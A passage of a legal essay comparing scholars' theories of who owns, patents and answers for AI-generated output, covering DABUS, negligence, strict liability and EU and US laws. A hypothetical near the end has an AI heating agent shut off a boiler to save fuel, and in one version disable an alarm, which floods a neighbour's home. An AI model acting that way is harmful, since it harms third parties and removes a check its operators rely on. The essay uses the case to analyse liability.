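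Actual contracts tend to favour the user. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have assigned its rights in the output to its customers. This supports Yanisky-Ravid's default more than Abbott's, and suggests that owners do not need to keep the rights to offer wide access. It is weaker evidence about responsibility, since a company may be glad to give up ownership if the blame passes to the user too.

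### The DABUS patent cases

Abbott tested his view in court with DABUS, another of Thaler's AI systems. According to Abbott, DABUS received only general training in basic concepts, combined them into a more complex idea and identified the result as new and important. Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming DABUS as the inventor and claiming the rights as its owner. Abbott and an international group of patent attorneys took the applications to 18 jurisdictions without charge.

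In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human, because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Abbott, who had been Thaler's lead counsel, told the senators that this was a serious mistake. He relied on a 1952 provision that the way an invention was made should not count against its patentability, which Congress passed after courts had asked whether an invention came from a "flash of genius". In his view, the Federal Circuit had brought the old test back by refusing patents for inventions conceived by AI.

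His argument is reasonable as policy but weaker as a reading of the statute. The 1952 sentence is in a section about whether an invention is obvious, and the court limited it to that question. Abbott acknowledged that it was there and asked Congress to amend the Act.

Thaler won in Australia in 2021, when a judge held that an AI system could be an inventor and that its owner had the best claim to the patent. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2022, and Australia's highest court declined to hear the case. South Africa granted the patents, but its patent office does not substantively examine applications, so the grant is weak evidence that the argument works. Abbott reported that by June 2023 Saudi Arabia had also accepted DABUS as the inventor.

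The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's applications in December 2023. It held that an inventor must be a natural person, so Thaler could not name the machine as inventor. It also held that owning the machine did not entitle him to the invention. The rule that gives the owner of a tree its fruit, or the owner of a cow its calves, applies to new physical property, and an invention is not a physical thing. The decision was a setback for both parts of Abbott's position.

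In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but it let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The owner of an AI system could therefore seek a patent without the system having legal status. Abbott had told the senators that he preferred this sort of solution to refusing the patent, although he thought naming the AI system was more honest.

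### US guidance on inventorship

The US Patent Office issued guidance in February 2024 for inventions that people make with AI. The Office borrowed a test for joint inventors to decide whether a human had made a significant contribution. In November 2025 it replaced this with simpler guidance, which treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. A human who uses an AI system must still conceive the invention, and the joint-inventor test applies only when several humans are involved.

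A chemist who designs a molecule with help from an AI system can therefore be the molecule's inventor, but someone who asks for a cure and receives a complete formula probably cannot. The Office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the person who asked for the cure has a reason to exaggerate their part. Abbott warned about this false credit and recommended that applicants should have to disclose when an AI system does the work of an inventor. Congress could require that disclosure without letting anyone name the system as the inventor.

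### Who pays for harm

In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott argues that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. This rule connects his writing on patents with his writing on accidents. Under it, an invention should qualify for a patent whether a person or a machine made it, and the law should judge a machine's conduct in an accident by a standard like the one it applies to people.

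In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) starts from the claim that machines are, or could become, much safer than people. He thinks existing law discourages their use, because manufacturers and retailers are probably strictly liable for injuries their machines cause, while a human driver is liable only for negligence. He would let a manufacturer avoid strict liability by showing that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. A court would then ask whether the machine's act was careless, without examining its design.

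Under Abbott's approach, if a driverless car hits a cyclist, the manufacturer pays only if a careful driver would have stopped in time. The computer takes a person's place in the test, but it does not become a legal person and it pays nothing. In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) applies the argument to suppliers of AI more generally. He also suggests that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge human drivers against the computers.

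This would encourage manufacturers to replace dangerous drivers, but some victims would lose compensation that strict liability would have given them. The change may also be smaller than Abbott suggests. In many American cases about a product's design, the victim already has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which is close to proving negligence.

Yanisky-Ravid usually holds the user liable because the user benefits from the AI system. Abbott separates benefit from liability, so the system's owner can own the patents while the manufacturer pays for accidents. If a delivery firm buys a driverless van that runs a red light because of its software, Abbott's approach makes more sense, since the manufacturer can correct the fault in every van. Yanisky-Ravid's is better if the firm ignored a warning to repair the brakes. Her exception for parties who cause the damage would also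 let a court hold the manufacturer liable, but then the user's benefit would no longer decide the case.

### Punishing AI

Abbott has also considered whether a court could convict an AI system of a crime. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) discuss cases where a system does something that would be criminal for a human, such as buying illegal drugs, and prosecutors can find no person to charge. They construct a case for punishing the system by analogy with companies, which courts already convict. Punishment might deter other crimes and express society's condemnation.

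In the end, Abbott and Sarch reject the idea because it could be costly and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps wider civil liability. Abbott therefore agrees with Yanisky-Ravid that the machine itself should not be charged. Its owner would have to pay any fine, and a court can order someone to switch the machine off without convicting it.

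## Inventions, training data and physical harm

Yanisky-Ravid has written two articles on whether inventions made by AI systems should be patentable, and they reach opposite conclusions. In 2018 she and Xiaoqiong (Jackie) Liu argued that nobody should be able to patent them, but in 2020 she and Regina Jin proposed a special patent for them. Between these two articles, she and Sean Hallisey wrote about training data and proposed duties for the firms that build AI systems.

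### Two patent proposals

A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu thought patents were unsuitable for AI-made inventions because the systems work autonomously, too many people contribute to them for anyone to be the single inventor, and the usual reasons for intellectual property assume a human creator. A company could instead profit from its inventions by reaching the market first, selling licences or using electronic controls against copying. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu preferred this to another proposal of the time, which was to keep patents for AI-made inventions but revise the test of obviousness.

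Under that test, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Two years later, in *Summoning a New Artificial Intelligence Patent Model*, Yanisky-Ravid and Jin (2020) proposed such a revision, which would ask what is obvious to "a skilled person using an ordinary AI tool in the art". This test should be harder to pass because a chemist with such a tool may quickly find a molecule that once took a research team years to discover.

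Their separate track would also cover AI systems themselves, including algorithms and trained models. Because it may be impossible to explain how a trained model reaches its results, the applicant would deposit a working copy, as applicants already do with microorganisms that are hard to describe. The patent office would use AI tools to examine applications faster, and the patents would expire sooner.

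Both proposals rest on the view that ordinary patent law does not suit AI, but they conflict on whether patents are needed at all. In 2020 Yanisky-Ravid and Jin distanced themselves from "complete abandonment of AI related patents", which is close to what she and Liu had recommended in 2018. She might reply that the earlier article attacked the existing system, and that a separate track is new. But she and Liu had considered an early lead in the market enough of a reward, and she and Jin did not. Bhandari (2021), who summarised the later article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that investors want the returns from exclusive rights, and that a drug company waiting for a patent may miss the peak of a pandemic. The later article also used the Multiplayer Model to support patents, which were supposed to encourage the many contributors to invest, whereas the earlier one had treated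 the number of contributors as a reason to refuse a patent.

She has kept to the later view of incentives. Her most prominent statements on AI since then have been two court briefs for Thaler. In the second, she and her co-signatories argued that refusing copyright to AI-generated works "threatens the foundations of American creativity, innovation, and economic growth", according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025).

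### An invention that nobody owns

If nobody holds a patent on an invention, anyone may make it. Suppose an AI system designs a bicycle brake and several manufacturers copy the design. When a brake fails, the injured cyclist can sue the company that made her bicycle, whether or not that company owns the design. Likewise, if someone else's patent covers the brake, every company that makes or sells it infringes, even if it has never heard of the patent.

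The people who make and sell an unowned invention are therefore responsible for it. If lawmakers had followed Yanisky-Ravid's 2018 advice, her ownership-based duty would have applied to nobody, just as it applies to nobody when a picture has no copyright owner. She partly saw the problem. In the 2017 article that The Trademark Reporter reprinted, she notes that accountability need not follow ownership under schemes such as strict liability or state responsibility, because the output may belong to the public. The separate patent track would again give these inventions an owner, but the rules that Bhandari lists cover only the grant and duration of patents, not harm.

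More inventions may be unowned than patent registers show. The law firm Sterne Kessler warns in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* that some patents may be invalid from the day they issue because an AI system contributed too much to the invention. A manufacturer could lose such a patent in court and still be liable for the faulty products it had sold.

### The AI Data Transparency Model

In *Equality and Privacy by Design* (2019), Yanisky-Ravid and Hallisey argue that regulation should focus more on the data an AI system learns from than on the program or its programmers. A system that learns from biased examples can discriminate even if its code has no errors. Amazon, for instance, abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". It had learned to do this from ten years of applications, most of them from men.

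A firm developing such a tool would go through four steps:

1. The firm discloses the data it used, which in Amazon's case would have revealed the shortage of women.
2. An auditor examines the data for bias and for misuse of personal information.
3. If the data pass, a government body certifies them, or a private institution does so where no such body exists. The firm can show the certificate to its customers.
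4. A firm that complies gets a safe harbor, meaning protection from legal liability.

The safe harbor is meant to attract firms while few rules require them to be open about their data. It is best understood as protection against claims that the certified data led to discrimination or a breach of privacy. The reasoning behind it does not extend to a carmaker whose vehicle hits someone, because a clean dataset doesn't show that the car is safe.

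Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, uses "carrot" for this kind of bargain, in which firms accept outside audits and disclose information in return for immunity. The bargain works only if the audits are reliable. A private auditor who depends on fees from the firms it examines has a reason to be lenient, and each lenient certificate could leave a victim without a claim. An audit of the data can also miss discrimination that appears only when the system runs, for example if the system uses postcodes as a stand-in for race.

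Lawmakers have since required disclosure about training data without offering immunity in exchange. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California has required something similar from developers of generative AI since January 2026.

The data model places duties on developers before anyone suffers harm, while the 2017 model makes users responsible afterwards. This division is sensible because only the developer can correct the training data and only the user can see how the system performs in a particular office. But if both models applied and a small employer bought a certified recruiting tool that still rejected women, the safe harbor would protect the developer and the employer would bear the whole cost of a fault in data it never saw. Legislators could avoid this by having the safe harbor protect developers from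 fines but not from victims' lawsuits.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue the supplier of screening software as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

### Strict liability and Vladeck

Yanisky-Ravid rejects strict liability for individuals in a single sentence, as "unjust and inefficient".

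David Vladeck starts from similar facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. He supports strict liability because in some crashes nobody can establish fault. He doesn't claim that driverless cars are unusually dangerous, and accepts that they will probably be safer than the cars they replace. A victim who did nothing wrong deserves compensation, he says, and the companies that create the cars can absorb the cost or spread it among buyers through the price. Strict liability would also save the expense of a long search for someone to blame and give companies a predictable rule to plan around.

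Vladeck also suggests treating the companies behind a car as a "common enterprise" and making them jointly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove whether the sensor or the software failed. The companies could then divide the damages among themselves. If this works, having many contributors is no longer a reason to hold the user responsible.

Vladeck would hold companies liable, while Yanisky-Ravid objects to holding individuals liable, so they disagree less than it seems. Her objection is reasonable for someone who buys a robot lawnmower, follows the manual and then faces ruin because the mower injured a child, but it is weak for the manufacturer. Rebecca Crootof, from whom Yanisky-Ravid took the idea of the accountability gap, also favours strict liability, but for states that use autonomous weapons.

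She cannot easily avoid strict liability under her own rule. If users pay only when they have been careless, the accountability gap remains, because it consists of cases where nobody was careless. If users pay even when they were careful, she has introduced strict liability for users, many of whom are individuals.

### From employment to accidents and crimes

Yanisky-Ravid suggests that the AI work-made-for-hire model could also help in criminal law and in tort law, which covers accidents and other civil wrongs. She mentions accidents involving driverless cars. She reasons that AI systems are software and software has copyright, so a solution from copyright law may be useful wherever AI causes harm. This argument is weak, because the software in an ordinary car's brakes has copyright too, and courts don't apply copyright law when the brakes fail.

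When a delivery driver runs a red light on the job and hits a cyclist, the employer must pay because of vicarious liability, not work made for hire. The driver must have committed a wrong in the course of the job, but the employer need not have done anything wrong. Vicarious liability is therefore strict for the employer, so Yanisky-Ravid's comparison with employment results in the kind of rule she calls unjust for individuals. A court would also have to decide when a machine has committed a wrong, which it could do by comparing the machine with a careful human driver, as Abbott does.

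Yanisky-Ravid says that an AI system acting autonomously resembles an independent contractor. This comparison is more problematic, because people who hire contractors are often not liable for the contractor's negligence. If a homeowner hires an electrician who carelessly starts a fire next door, the neighbour normally has to sue the electrician. There are exceptions, for example if the homeowner chose the electrician carelessly or controlled how the work was done, or if the job was especially dangerous. If the same rule applied to AI, the user of a highly autonomous system would escape liability unless an exception applied, and the person harmed could not sue the machine instead.

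She could repair this by treating every AI system as an employee and never as a contractor. Lior (2024) gives some support for that in *Holding AI Accountable*, calling it a fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents without principals (the people for whom agents act). Lior also thinks existing tort rules are flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Treating every system as an employee would keep a human or a firm responsible, but someone would still have to decide whether the principal is the user or the developer.

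Criminal law is a poorer fit, since conviction for a serious crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, and benefiting from a machine does not amount to one. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. By Yanisky-Ravid's definition Uber was the user, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility further from the user. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat has immunity from many driving offences, and a company is responsible for how the car drives. The government plans to bring the main provisions into force in 2027.

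### A driverless taxi run by its developer

Waymo designs its driving software, runs the taxis and collects the fares. It is both developer and user, so Yanisky-Ravid and Vladeck would both hold it liable. Yanisky-Ravid allows for this overlap, saying that a system's operator may also be its manufacturer.

The only complication is that the passenger could count as a user. In Yanisky-Ravid's examples, the user is often the person who tells the machine what to do, and a passenger tells the taxi where to go and benefits from the ride. Making the passenger pay for a collision would be absurd, so her definition of the user has to require some control over how the system does its work.

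In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, operated by a General Motors-owned company called Cruise, struck her and stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reached a settlement with her. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving regulators a false report about the accident, not for the injuries.

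Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A company in Cruise's position therefore could not use this defence for harm caused by its taxi. Air Canada tried a version of it in 2024, when it suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the idea and made the airline pay.

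AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new kind of liability. The victim still has to prove negligence or a defective product. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the accident, or that someone else, such as the driver who fled, was partly to blame.

In the European Union, the victim would have a stronger claim under the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, which expressly include software. A victim still has to show a defect, but a court can presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update under its control introduces later. The directive thus makes the developer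 responsible, which addresses much of Yanisky-Ravid's worry about systems that change after release.

### A small firm with a licensed AI agent

Suppose a property manager licenses an AI agent to control the heating in its buildings. One January night the agent turns off a boiler to save fuel. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the home of a neighbour who has no contract with the manager or the developer. Yanisky-Ravid would by default make the manager pay, because it uses the agent and benefits from the savings.

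Under ordinary American negligence law, the neighbour would have to show that the manager was careless. That may be easy if the manager set no minimum temperature or ignored an alarm. Liability is useful here because it gives the manager a reason to install a cheap safeguard. In an economic model of AI errors and human supervision, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops.

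Now suppose the developer updated the agent overnight, and the new version misread the temperature sensors and disabled the alarm. The manager could not have prevented the damage by watching more closely. Making the manager pay would compensate the neighbour but would not make the next accident less likely. Yanisky-Ravid's exception for other parties who cause the harm would let the neighbour sue the developer, which is the better result.

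However, the developer is not automatically liable under current American law. Steep writes in *Unlimited Liability* that, as of early 2026, a claim against an AI vendor typically requires proof of negligence. The manager may also be unable to recover its own losses. *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that courts threw out the disclaimers that once protected makers of physical products, but software companies can still use them, and customers have little power to negotiate. Yanisky-Ravid would let the parties reassign responsibility by contract, but in practice a large developer would write the contract and the small firm would have to pay for the harm.

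Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose models that most AI agents run on. Since there is little regulation in advance, he expects tort law to be the main check on these companies for now. In the case of the property manager's agent, a court would ask whether the developer tested the update with reasonable care. The advantage is that the court would examine the decision that caused the damage, but the neighbour would need access to the developer's records and probably an expert witness. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey write that the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems has defeated some scholars and led others to deal with one kind of harm at a time.

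Under the revised EU directive, the neighbour would not have to prove a lack of care. The developer would be liable if the agent was defective, and could not exclude that liability by contract. But the directive protects only individuals, and it does not cover property they use exclusively for work. If the water had ruined a dentist's surgery, the dentist would have to rely on national law.

National law also governs any claim that the manager was careless. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier against both developers and users. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and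 it did so that October.

A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would reverse Yanisky-Ravid's default. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If it became law and covered the model behind the heating agent, the neighbour could sue the developer over the shutdown, even though the manager ran the agent and saved on fuel. The manager would then have less reason to install an alarm, unless it remained liable for its own carelessness.

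Haykel also discusses a no-fault scheme that would compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. The neighbour would get paid sooner. But if every company paid the same contribution, neither the manager nor the developer would save money by being more careful.
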